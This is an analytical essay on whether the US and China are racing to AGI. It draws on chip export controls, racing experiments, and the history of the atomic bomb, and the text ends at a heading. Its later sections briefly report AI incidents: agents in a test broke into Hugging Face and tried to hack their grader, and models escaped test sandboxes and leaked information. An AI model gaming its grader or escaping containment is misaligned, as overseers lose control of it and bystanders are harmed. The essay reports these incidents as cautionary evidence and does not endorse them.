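A's final mistake is to forget that its own restrictions gave B a reason to mobilise. Suppose A initially thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that B was always committed to racing. Without the restrictions, B might have had a 90 per cent chance of mobilising if it was committed and a 10 per cent chance if it wasn't, so mobilisation would have raised A's estimate to 79 per cent. With the restrictions, those chances might be 95 and 80 per cent, so the same mobilisation should raise A's estimate only to about 34 per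 cent.

B could also mobilise without coming to believe in AGI, because it needs its own chips once A cuts off its supply. The two sides would then escalate over chips, which could be expensive and hostile without being a race to AGI.

### The chip controls since 2022

The first American chip controls are weak evidence for the first step in this chain. In October 2022, the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China. Its main justification was the Chinese military's use of advanced computing, and ChatGPT did not appear until the following month. American officials clearly feared what China could do with the chips, but it is much less clear that they thought China was racing to AGI.

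AGI had become part of the American debate by January 2025, when President Biden issued a broader rule on chip exports. ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast about the rule, was subtitled "Can Biden Secure the AGI?" But one guest, Jimmy Goodrich, said the rule was meant to keep America's lead in AI data centres and stop chips being diverted to China. An official could have both goals without expecting AGI.

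China's policy of self-reliance in chips is older than the US export controls. Beijing set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and published its Made in China 2025 plan the year after. The controls probably strengthened the policy by showing that Washington was willing to cut off supplies.

There is little sign that American talk of a Manhattan Project convinced Beijing that AGI would be decisive. Five months after the US-China commission proposed one, Xi told the Politburo to pursue self-reliance and applications, and did not mention AGI. He may have drawn conclusions that he kept private. Rendall and colleagues warn that the race narrative may make China feel compelled to race, but nobody has yet documented a Chinese decision that bears out this prediction.

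The best-documented cycle involves evasion of American chip controls. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, reports that data centres in Southeast Asia have rented more and more computing capacity to Chinese customers since the 2022 controls. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that such remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. American officials responded with another set of controls. The first restriction helped cause the Chinese behaviour that prompted the next, but the cycle required only that Chinese companies wanted good chips.

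Washington and Beijing have also shown that they can interrupt such a cycle. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries at least half owned by companies already on it. China's commerce ministry called this "extremely egregious", according to The Sun's *US expands export blacklist to include Chinese subsidiaries*. In October China announced much wider controls on its exports of rare earths, which many industries need. Trump and Xi then agreed a truce, and in November Washington suspended the blacklist rule for a year (Swanson 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). Someone who favours the spiral model could say that talks calmed both sides, but a Chinese official could just as well conclude that firmness had worked, as the deterrence model would predict.

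### The rule of 16 November 2026

The latest American rule covers computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a lawyers' summary, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that provides more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China or certain other countries. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at roughly 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. The rule can also apply to chips already installed if a data centre starts using them for such customers. Exporters need licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil as well.

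The rule would be an ambiguous signal even to a careful Chinese analyst. Its limit of 330 chips is far below what companies use to train frontier models, so it affects many ordinary services too. But it isn't a complete ban, because officials will review licence applications case by case, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The document that sets out the rule also formally cancelled Biden's rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration had already declined to enforce.

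The reported motives for the chip rule have little to do with AGI. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) describes a Commerce Department "scrambling" to look tough after reports that it had ignored chip smuggling. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in Biden's White House, attributed the rule to the controversy around Jensen Huang, who had just resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule as protecting American leadership in the race for super intelligence, but he may have meant AI in general, which is how Washington now uses the term.

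Beijing's public response does not suggest that it drew this conclusion. On 17 November the commerce ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction" and threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, but also asked for talks, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. The foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion that held back China's high-tech industries. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, the academic Chen Hong attributed the rule to domestic political pressure and power struggles between US government departments. If Chinese leaders agree with him, they have learned more from the rule about politics in Washington than about AGI.

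Chinese officials have complained before that American controls are meant to contain China. In May 2025, after Washington warned companies about using Huawei's chips, the commerce ministry replied that "tripping others won't make you run faster", according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct Huawei chip curbs* (2025). Officials might say the same in public even if they privately thought Washington was close to AGI, so the complaint is only modest evidence of what they believe.

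Xi also has reasons not to respond by mobilising for AGI. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes a tacit bargain in which Washington held off new technology restrictions and China kept critical minerals flowing. He could retaliate by restricting minerals instead. Investors expected the rule to help China's chip industry and hurt its AI labs. Shares in SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, rose by as much as 9 per cent, while those of the model developers MiniMax and Z.AI fell by more than 6 per cent.

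The evidence so far is therefore much stronger for a spiral over chips than for one over AGI. Each government restricts something the other needs and calls its own measures defensive. But the evidence does not show that Beijing has concluded from American behaviour that AGI is decisive and changed its plans as a result.

### Who tells the story of a race

The belief that would start such a spiral is that China is racing the United States to superintelligence in order to gain lasting dominance. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI governance, concludes that this story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues, who quote this passage, add that neither country yet has the secrecy and technology controls that were typical of the nuclear arms race.

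In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, Ó hÉigeartaigh finds it plausible that AI will at some point let the leading country keep its advantage indefinitely and turn it into global power. But he objects to the claim that China is already racing for that advantage. He thinks this claim is dangerous because it could cause the race it describes.

Part of his explanation is that technology companies gain from the story. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote in August 2026 of the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". But Nvidia earns money by selling chips to China, and Huang was the industry's most prominent opponent of the chip controls. Commercial interest therefore explains the campaign against regulation better than it explains the controls.

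Warnings about China can be true even when they benefit the people who make them, and those who take the threat more seriously can point to real ambition. China's 2017 plan aimed to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. Eddie Wu has said that AGI is now Alibaba's primary objective. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group developed their latest models with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bans from export to China. If he is right, these companies have gone to considerable trouble to stay near the frontier.

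Governments also underestimate their rivals. The American missile build-up that began with an exaggerated estimate of the Soviet lead is often cited as an example of threat inflation. But in 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter compared later US forecasts with what the Soviet Union actually built. He found that the forecasts had been too low through much of the 1960s, so an analyst who had learned only to distrust alarming estimates would have been wrong for years.

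Ó hÉigeartaigh's narrow claim still holds up fairly well, because the evidence of Chinese ambition doesn't show a government trying to reach superintelligence first. But the same evidence counts against the more reassuring idea that China will be content to follow if the US government stops talking about a race.

### Races in the laboratory

Governments rarely let researchers watch them decide whether to race, so some researchers have studied volunteers instead. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and analysed data from 338. They played in pairs, as two companies racing to develop a technology. In each round, a player chose either Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more. The race had a 20 per cent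 chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round.

Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. But a winner who had always chosen Unsafe had a 10, 60 or 90 per cent chance of losing everything, depending on the group. Choosing Unsafe half the time halved that chance.

Players had a strong incentive to cheat. In a nine-round race with the 90 per cent risk, two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 points each, and two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 7 each. But a player who chose Unsafe just once, against someone who always chose Safe, would take the whole prize and could expect about 99 points.

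Both predictions the researchers registered in advance failed. Players chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 per cent, and their general willingness to gamble didn't predict their choices. In the group with a 10 per cent risk, which the researchers added later, players chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time.

The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that the opponent's last move best predicted a player's next choice. When a player had just chosen Safe and the gap was about average, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. The result in the paper's title is weaker. After both players had chosen Safe, those who were behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two full analyses (p = 0.048, against 0.113 in the other).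 After a player had chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, the estimated effect of being behind was slightly in the opposite direction.

These players could see each other's moves, positions and risks, so they had little to misread. The experiment therefore examines retaliation and catching up, not whether mistaken beliefs about what a rival believes can start a race. The danger also fell only on the winner, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone. Above all, the players were strangers competing for a few pounds over 20 minutes, with no intelligence agencies, voters or years to reconsider. The results show that people who aren't unusually fond of risk can still answer one risky move with another, but are very weak evidence about what Xi or Trump would do.

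Language models are no better as substitutes for governments. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had seven models play the same game among themselves and compared 420 of their records with 340 from the human players. In the first five rounds, humans chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time, while the models ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Most models also repeated a few patterns of play, whereas the humans varied widely.

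Pham and colleagues also tested whether a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. When they replaced the words "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q, the model's choices seemed to depend on which letter stood for which word.

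## The atomic bomb: racing a rival that had decided not to race

The atomic bomb is a better test than a game between volunteers, because historians can read what governments believed as they decided whether to race. The United States began its crash programme in 1942, largely because it feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Some months earlier, the German army had decided that a bomb would come too late to matter in the war.

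### The German decision

German chemists discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, at the end of 1938. In September 1939 the army's weapons office, Army Ordnance, took over the research, according to Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*. About a hundred scientists became involved, according to the New York Review of Books. The historian Mark Walker, in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb* (1990), finds that by the end of 1941 the German scientists had established that a reactor could produce both energy and explosive material. British and American scientists had reached almost exactly the same point.

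In a 150-page report, project scientists then urged the army to start work on an industrial scale, though they admitted a bomb was still rather distant. Army Ordnance refused because the war was going badly, other weapons needed the same resources, and some reactor materials were scarce. Nobody reopened the question later.

Accounts differ on who made this decision and when. The Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb* dates it to June 1942, when the physicist Werner Heisenberg voiced doubts at a meeting with Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister. Heisenberg told much the same story in 1946. Walker finds that Army Ordnance had decided alone, more than half a year before the meeting, and thinks Heisenberg preferred a version that gave him a large part.

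In 1942 Heisenberg was trying to keep the research going. If officials lost interest, the army could call up his colleagues for the front. In a talk for political leaders, he described uranium 235 and plutonium as explosives of unimaginable effect. He argued that Germany had to continue because the Americans were probably working on a bomb, but he didn't promise one in time for the war, according to Walker's summary for the Deutsches Museum. Speer supported the research, but it stayed in the laboratory. Heisenberg later estimated that it cost about a thousandth of the $2 billion the United States spent, according to Time's *The Bomb That Didn't Go Off*.

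German leaders therefore decided against the bomb because it would take too long, not because they thought it was impossible. Until 1942 they expected to win the war soon and had no use for a weapon that would take years. After that they expected a longer war, but they kept to their decision because they could see that a bomb still wouldn't be ready before the war ended.

They were probably right about Germany's own chances. The American programme, the Manhattan Project, took 35 months from its formal start in August 1942 to the first test in July 1945. If Germany had started in January 1942 and kept the same pace, it would have had a bomb in December 1944, five months before it surrendered. But it would have had to match American industry while Allied aircraft bombed its factories. After the war Heisenberg told a British physicist that Germany could never have done anything on that scale.

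Heisenberg also implied that he and his colleagues had held back for moral reasons. Walker finds no documents to support this, and asks why they would have obstructed a weapon they knew couldn't be ready during the war. Even a friendlier account, *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016), says the government dropped the idea because it would take years of industrial effort, and adds that Heisenberg was relieved.

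### Why the Allies expected a German bomb

The American programme began slowly. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build extremely powerful bombs. In October a government committee set aside $6,000 for uranium and graphite. The British were more confident that a bomb would work. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a few kilograms of nearly pure uranium 235 would be enough for a bomb that an aircraft could carry.

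Their memorandum led the British government to set up the MAUD Committee. By mid-1941 the committee had concluded that about 11 kilograms of enriched uranium would make a bomb, and it recommended an urgent project, ideally with the Americans. *The Atomic Bomb* (Nagamiya, 2026) says that the committee's reports reached Washington in July 1941 and profoundly changed American views on whether a bomb was feasible.

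The same news made Germany more frightening, because if a bomb was easier to build than the Americans had thought, it was easier for Germany too. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, many of the Americans believed Germany might be as much as two years ahead. On 22 June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the atomic laboratory in Chicago, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before he expected American bombs to be ready. Heisenberg's meeting with Speer took place the same month that Compton wrote this.

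Alex Wellerstein, the historian who writes the blog Restricted Data, notes that Compton had no access to intelligence about Germany. Compton assumed that German physicists were as clever and well informed as his own, and he was right. He also wrongly assumed that German officials would draw the same conclusion from the same physics. Those officials thought a bomb would be harder and riskier to build than the Americans did, and they had less industry to spare for it.

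Compton's warning also served his aim of getting Washington to speed up the American programme. Heisenberg used the same argument in Berlin that year, telling his government that the enemy was probably working on a bomb. He too lacked good information about the other side. Washington responded with a crash programme and Berlin with a modest research budget. Fear of a rival can't explain that difference, but the Americans also thought they could finish a bomb in time to use it.

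The early fear of Germany was still reasonable. Germans had discovered fission, the army had taken charge of the research, and Walker considers the two countries' projects comparable until the summer of 1942. The Allies' more serious mistake was changing their minds so slowly afterwards.

### How long the mistake lasted

Paul Rosbaud, an Austrian scientist who spied for Britain, may have learned of Germany's decision almost immediately. Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018), a popular account, says he heard at a Berlin restaurant in June 1942 that Germany would not go ahead with a bomb. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German project was making no real progress. Its officers could easily account for Heisenberg's movements and saw no sign of the factories that a bomb would need.

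They passed this on to General Leslie Groves, the Manhattan Project's military director. In January 1944 he agreed that Germany was unlikely to use an atomic weapon, but wrote that "we cannot afford to accept it as a final conclusion". The British had found no sign of a bomb programme, but that did not rule one out, and there were repeated reports that Germany had enough raw material for a bomb.

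The more easily Germany could have hidden a programme, the less Groves should have learned from the failed search. Suppose he thought there was a 50 per cent chance that a programme existed, and a 40 per cent chance that British agents would miss it if it did. Finding nothing should then have lowered his estimate that one existed to about 29 per cent. If the chance of missing it was only 5 per cent, his estimate should have fallen to about 5 per cent.

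The Americans had good reason to move towards the second figure as their own factories grew. Wellerstein thinks the size of the American effort made it increasingly clear that Germany could not mount a similar one, and that the Allies would probably notice if it tried. Robert Furman, who handled foreign intelligence for the project, used the same reasoning when he inspected Japan after the war. He said a 40,000-square-foot warehouse wouldn't have worried him, because the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, covered a million square feet.

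American leaders changed their account of the race during 1944. In February Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told members of Congress that the country was "probably in a race with the enemy". In June he told some of the same people that it "had been in a serious race" early in the effort.

More direct evidence came from the Alsos mission, a team of scientists and intelligence officers who followed Allied troops through Europe and seized papers, equipment and eventually the German physicists. In November 1944 the team reached Strasbourg, where its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, found many papers, including correspondence with Heisenberg. He concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. Groves doesn't seem to have been fully convinced until the spring of 1945, when the Allies had captured the remaining people and material.

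Goudsmit was right that Germany had no bomb but wrong about the reason. He thought the Germans had misunderstood the physics and believed a bomb would be a reactor running out of control. His evidence included a second-hand report that a German institute had estimated a bomb's minimum mass at eight tons, but the estimate was for a reactor. According to Walker, Goudsmit assumed that because the Americans had succeeded, the Germans should have known a bomb was feasible, so he looked for a blunder to explain why they had not built one. An analyst who correctly observes that China isn't racing to AGI could make the same mistake by assuming its leaders don't understand the technology.

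*New light on Hitler's bomb* (Karlsch and Walker, 2005) challenged the Alsos findings with controversial evidence that German physicists built and tested some kind of nuclear device late in the war. Wellerstein doesn't find Karlsch's final thesis compelling, but he thinks some of Karlsch's documents show that Alsos missed things.

### Why the project outlived its reason

The project began as a deterrent against a German bomb, but by the time the Allies were sure that Germany was not building one, they had other uses in mind for their own. In June 1943 Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's chief scientific organiser, told the president that the programme's emphasis would change if they planned to use the bomb against Japan instead of Germany. Wellerstein describes how the project gradually became an effort to build a weapon for first use against a country that had no atomic bomb.

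Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, noticed the change. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 essay, he recalls Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an American ally. Rotblat admits he can't vouch for the exact words.

Rotblat already doubted that the Germans were close to a bomb. In an interview in Underwood's *Joseph Rotblat* (2009), he said he had realised this as soon as he saw how much effort the bomb required even from the Americans, whose industry the war had left intact. But he couldn't be sure, so he stayed for most of the year. In November James Chadwick, who led the British team, told him that intelligence showed the Germans were not working on a bomb, and he immediately asked to leave, according to OSTI's *Joseph Rotblat*. Security officers produced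 a file accusing him of planning to parachute into Poland with atomic secrets for the Soviets. He refuted it, agreed to say he was leaving because he was worried about his wife in Poland, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944.

OSTI describes Rotblat as the only scientist who left Los Alamos during the war for moral reasons. He later listed the reasons his colleagues gave for staying. Most often, they wanted to know whether their calculations were right. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared harming their careers. Rotblat thought most scientists had no moral qualms and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

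Groves had less reason than anyone to declare the race over. Wellerstein writes that uncertainty about Germany was convenient for Groves, because even a late German bomb was a bad enough prospect to justify almost anything. His caution may have been sincere, but he had reason to express it either way.

Walker, in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, finds it hard to imagine that the United States would have spent so much on such a futuristic weapon without the German project and credible reports about it. If he is right, the United States had a bomb by 1945 because it feared a German one that was never close to completion. The British had their own scientific case for the weapon, so someone might well have built it later without that fear, but probably not during the war.

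### What Germany and Japan got wrong

The Germans underestimated the United States even more than the Americans had overestimated Germany. After Germany surrendered, the British held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house with microphones hidden in the walls. When the news of Hiroshima came on 6 August 1945, Heisenberg at first attributed the story to "some dilettante in America who knows very little about it". He and his colleagues believed it only after hearing the BBC's evening broadcast.

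The Germans had long suspected that the Americans were interested in a bomb. In September 1941 Heisenberg visited his mentor Niels Bohr in occupied Copenhagen and told him that the Germans were working on atomic weapons. He claimed after the war that he had hoped physicists on both sides would agree not to build them. Walker thinks he wanted to learn how far the Americans had got, because he was afraid they would drop atomic bombs on Germany. But Restricted Data's *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013) concludes from the Farm Hall transcripts that the Germans had no specific intelligence about the project. When two of the scientists tried to recall signs of Allied work, they could remember only some from 1940.

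Japan made a similar forecast more formally, through a navy committee that met several times between July 1942 and March 1943 to decide whether a bomb was feasible. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Japanese Atomic Bomb Project* (2016), the committee concluded that the United States was probably working on a bomb, but that neither it nor Germany could finish one during the war. It thought Japan would need ten years. The committee then disbanded, and its chairman turned to radar. The physicist Yoshio Nishina, who took part, seems to have kept the committee's view. In *Atomic plans return to Japan*, Guinnessy quotes the weapons expert Herbert York, who believed that Nishina said near the end of his project that not even the Americans could build a bomb during the war.

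The army and another part of the navy continued with small programmes. Nishina's project for the army had begun in 1941, and the navy's project in Kyoto started with less than $80,000. The army's liaison officer once asked Nishina why he didn't use 10 kilograms of ordinary explosive if a bomb needed 10 kilograms of uranium. The programmes lacked uranium, and expeditions as far away as Mongolia and Burma failed to find any.

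Less than two and a half years after the committee's last meeting, the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan. The committee's forecast about America was badly wrong, but a correct one would not have made a Japanese bomb worth attempting, because Japan needed ten years to build one and the race ended in three. A better forecast could have helped Japan's leaders decide how long to keep fighting.

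The American race to build the bomb didn't provoke a German or Japanese one. An arms race spirals only when each side can see what the other is doing, and the Manhattan Project was secret enough that Germany and Japan never learned how large it was.

### Stalin before and after Hiroshima

The Soviet Union was better informed. Its spies in Britain obtained the MAUD findings in the autumn of 1941, within months of the US government receiving them. In 1943 the Soviet government set up a laboratory under the physicist Igor Kurchatov, but the project remained small while the country was fighting for survival. When President Truman told Stalin in July 1945 that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force, Stalin showed little interest.

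On 20 August, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed an edict of the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) that created a Special Committee to supervise nuclear research and the development of a bomb. Lavrenty Beria, who ran the secret police, took charge of the committee and all intelligence work on the subject. *Stalin and the bomb* (Holloway, 1994) devotes two chapters to Hiroshima and how Stalin drove the programme forward afterwards.

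Stalin played down the bomb in public, telling the journalist Alexander Werth in September 1946 that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves and could not decide a war. A foreign analyst should have learned almost nothing from this, because Stalin had reason to say it whether or not he believed it. If he thought the bomb was decisive, admitting that before he had one would have made him look vulnerable. The secret edict was far better evidence of his priorities, but no foreign government could read it.

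Stalin may have meant part of what he said. The United States had about nine atomic bombs in mid-1946, too few to destroy a country as large as the Soviet Union. He could have doubted that atomic bombs would win a war and still refused to let the United States be the only country that had them.

Soviet physicists learned little about the basic theory of the bomb from Hiroshima, but the bombing proved to their leaders that one could be built and that the Americans would use it. The end of the war also freed people and money for the project, so the bombing was probably not the only reason for the change. But Germany had surrendered in May, and Stalin did not create the committee until after Hiroshima.

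The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, earlier than most Western experts had thought possible. Many people credit its spies in the United States for the speed, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Stalin was a fairly successful fast follower who let others prove that the bomb worked and then copied it within about four years.

### What carries over to AGI

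Compton's mistake was a form of mirror-imaging, which means assuming that a rival thinks as you do. An American who thinks AGI is near could easily repeat it by assuming that Beijing has drawn the same conclusion from the same research papers. The German case shows that even equally good scientists can reach different conclusions.

A race that starts from fear of a rival may also continue after the fear has gone. If Washington began a national AGI programme because of China and then learned that China was not racing, the programme's staff, suppliers and military customers would probably have found other reasons to continue it by then. Officials who wanted to be able to stop the programme would need to decide in advance what evidence would change their minds, and who besides the programme's director would judge it.

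The comparison is weaker on timing. German officials could dismiss the bomb because they didn't expect it before the war ended. The United States and China face no such deadline. A Chinese official who expects AGI in 15 years can't dismiss it as too late to matter, and he can reconsider every year as new models appear. Doubt about AGI is therefore likely to be less stable than German doubt about the bomb.

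Hiroshima also showed in a single day that an atomic bomb could work. AGI may instead arrive through a series of better models, with experts disagreeing at each step about whether it has come, so a skeptical government might never see one event that forced it to change its mind. An AI that did most AI research would be closer to such an event, but its developer could keep it secret.

The Manhattan Project was a secret government programme, while companies lead the work on AGI, largely in public view. China can therefore see far more of the American effort than Germany could. The US government also has less control over its pace. Roosevelt could have closed Los Alamos with an order, but a president who wanted to stop AGI development would have to restrain several large companies and their investors.

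The United States was the only country with the bomb for four years, but this did not let it dominate the Soviet Union. People who doubt that AGI would be decisive can fairly cite this, since four years is much longer than most estimates of the American lead in AI. But bombs could not design better bombs, so someone who expects AGI to improve itself will see the American monopoly as weak evidence of how long a lead in AGI would last or what it would be worth.

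Finally, the two sides had little reason to fear that both would lose control of the bomb. Its makers worried about which government would have it and what that government would do. They also asked whether an explosion might set fire to the atmosphere and kill everyone, but they used known physics to calculate that it would not, whereas nobody can yet do a similar calculation for AGI.

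## Why warning a rival about AGI can draw it into the race

Hiroshima showed Stalin how terrible the atomic bomb was, and he responded by building one. People who try to alarm a government that doubts AGI run a similar risk, because the government may come to want AGI as well as fear it. In *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, the blogger Smith (2026) wants Americans to make China "properly scared" of AI, which could have this effect.

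### How a warning can backfire

The argument has four premises. First, a government that doubts AGI thinks it won't be very powerful. Second, only a powerful AI could cause a worldwide disaster, so anyone who convinces this government of the danger must also convince it that AGI would be powerful. Third, a government that thinks AGI would be powerful will want to have it first. Fourth, this desire will outweigh the government's new fear of a disaster.

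The last premise depends on how the warning changes the doubter's beliefs. In an invented example, a doubter gives AGI a 20 per cent chance of being very powerful, and thinks its makers would then have a 90 per cent chance of keeping control. Racing costs 20. The doubter expects to gain 100 if it builds a powerful AGI and controls it, and to lose 200 if the AGI escapes. Racing is therefore worth

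0.2 × (0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200) − 20 = −6,

and the doubter stays out. A warning then raises the chance that AGI is powerful to 60 per cent and lowers the chance of keeping control to 80. The doubter now sees a 12 per cent chance of disaster instead of 2, but racing is worth 4, so it joins. If the warning had lowered the chance of control to 70 per cent, racing would have been worth −14. A warning that changed only the doubter's view of control, from 90 to 70 per cent, would have made racing worth −18.

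The example assumes that the doubter can avoid the disaster by staying out. If a rival will build the same AGI anyway, and is just as likely to lose control of it, the doubter faces the loss of 200 whatever it does, so it only has to compare the gain with the cost. Racing is then worth −2 before the warning and 28 after it, or 22 if the warning puts the chance of control at 70 per cent. A country that keeps racing while it warns others is therefore much more likely to draw them in than one that has stopped.

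A warning about AGI may raise a government's estimate of both the harm from losing control and the advantage of winning. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a race model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that treats these as separate quantities. The model seems to favour warnings. In one of its outcomes, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it. The laggard stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, but not when it has fewer chips.

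Evidence that a developer lost control of its AI comes closest to making a rival fear AGI without also making it want AGI. In July 2026, during a test, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei stresses that they attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. OpenAI had not wanted any of this, so the incident gives a rival a reason not to want such agents. Still, an intelligence service might notice mainly that a swarm of them can break into a company.

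A doubter could learn more about control and less about American power by reproducing such failures in its own laboratories, as Hu Naying's institute in Beijing has done. A demonstration that AI can find enemy submarines or plan air strikes would teach it almost nothing about control.

### AlphaGo, ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Several breakthroughs have supposedly changed Beijing's mind about AI. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and China's Ke Jie in May 2017, and the State Council issued its AI plan that July. In his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, the investor Kai-Fu Lee called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment".

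The order of events is well documented, but the claim that AlphaGo prompted the plan is an interpretation. Officials could hardly have drafted such a long plan in the two months after Ke Jie's defeat. They had time to react to the earlier match, but Chinese ministries had already published a three-year AI programme in May 2016, and the White House released its own AI plans that October. AlphaGo may have added urgency to work already under way. The plan mentions AGI only once, which suggests that AlphaGo did not convince officials that AGI was near.

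ChatGPT probably had a clearer effect. Five months after its release, the Politburo told officials to attach importance to 通用人工智能, the disputed phrase for AGI, and to preventing risks, both in the same sentence of the official summary. So China's leaders became more interested in AI's power and its dangers at about the same time, as the dilemma predicts. But the summary did not mention ChatGPT or specify the risks, and that month's draft rules for generative AI were largely about controlling content.

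DeepSeek's success in January 2025 could have raised Beijing's estimate of its chances of winning by showing that Chinese labs could compete. Four weeks later, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting between Xi and leading entrepreneurs. This shows that Xi valued the company, but in April Xi was still telling the Politburo to emphasise self-reliance and applications. The effect on some Americans is easier to document. Within days of DeepSeek's success, Amodei argued that it had made chip controls even more important than they had been a week earlier.

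### What Beijing learned from Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, the model found and patched a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video and audio library, without human help. It also escaped from a sandbox, a closed test environment, and leaked information to the open internet. Anthropic said that some of the model's cyber skills had emerged from general improvements rather than deliberate training. The company withheld the model from the public but gave a limited version to about a dozen large organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, for defensive work.

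A Chinese official could have drawn at least three lessons from this. The sandbox escape suggested AI might slip out of its makers' control. The model's hacking skills suggested China was vulnerable to the United States. Its overall strength suggested Chinese labs were falling behind.

Chinese technology writers quickly grasped the last of these. ChinaTalk found that few loudly doubted Anthropic's claims. Founder Park, a publication for entrepreneurs, worried that if leading labs stopped selling their best models, trailing labs could no longer distil those models or easily find out how they worked.

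In May the Los Angeles Times reported "shared alarm in Beijing and Washington", which had led officials to discuss an emergency channel for AI. Daniel Remler, a former State Department official, told the newspaper that Mythos had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair". He added that leaders of China's top labs were already complaining about their lack of compute before Mythos, so the model probably deepened this worry rather than created it. His account is about technologists, and the newspaper's evidence for alarm in Beijing came from American officials.

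Better evidence of what Chinese officials thought came in August. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that officials in Beijing saw models like Mythos as potential offensive weapons, and questioned why Anthropic was denying China access for normal purposes. *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, the article in The Business Times, also quotes Wu Xinbo of Fudan University, who said that American AI companies could share customers' data with the US military. The officials seem mainly to have felt vulnerable. If their main fear had been that Mythos would escape its makers' control, they would have had less reason to want access to it.

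Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, also treated Mythos as a hacking tool in his September article. Kyle Chan of Brookings thought Beijing had realised it must move faster and use AI to repair its own weak points, according to a *New York Times* report carried in Spanish by Infobae. A government that thinks this way wants better models of its own when it sees a dangerous American one.

There is also some evidence that China is learning that AI could be hard to control. Chan told the Los Angeles Times (*AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi’s visit to Washington*) that Xi had named losing control of the technology as a risk in his July speech, and that China was watching incidents like the one at Hugging Face very closely. On 1 September, China's internet regulator called for vigilance about frontier models that bypass sandboxes.

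But Mythos was only one possible cause of this concern. Realtid's *Kina rustar för att AI ska slita sig* notes that the regulator had already warned in its September 2025 safety framework that AI might make a sudden, unexpected leap in intelligence and then start gathering resources. Moonshot's Kimi K3 also got past a test sandbox at the UK AI Security Institute in August, so Chinese regulators had an incident with a Chinese model to worry about.

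Beijing therefore seems to have learned from Mythos mainly how vulnerable it is to the United States. Chinese labs also saw how far behind they were. Neither lesson requires a belief in AGI, because a government can fear a very good hacking tool without thinking that its owner will soon dominate the world.

### The call to slow down

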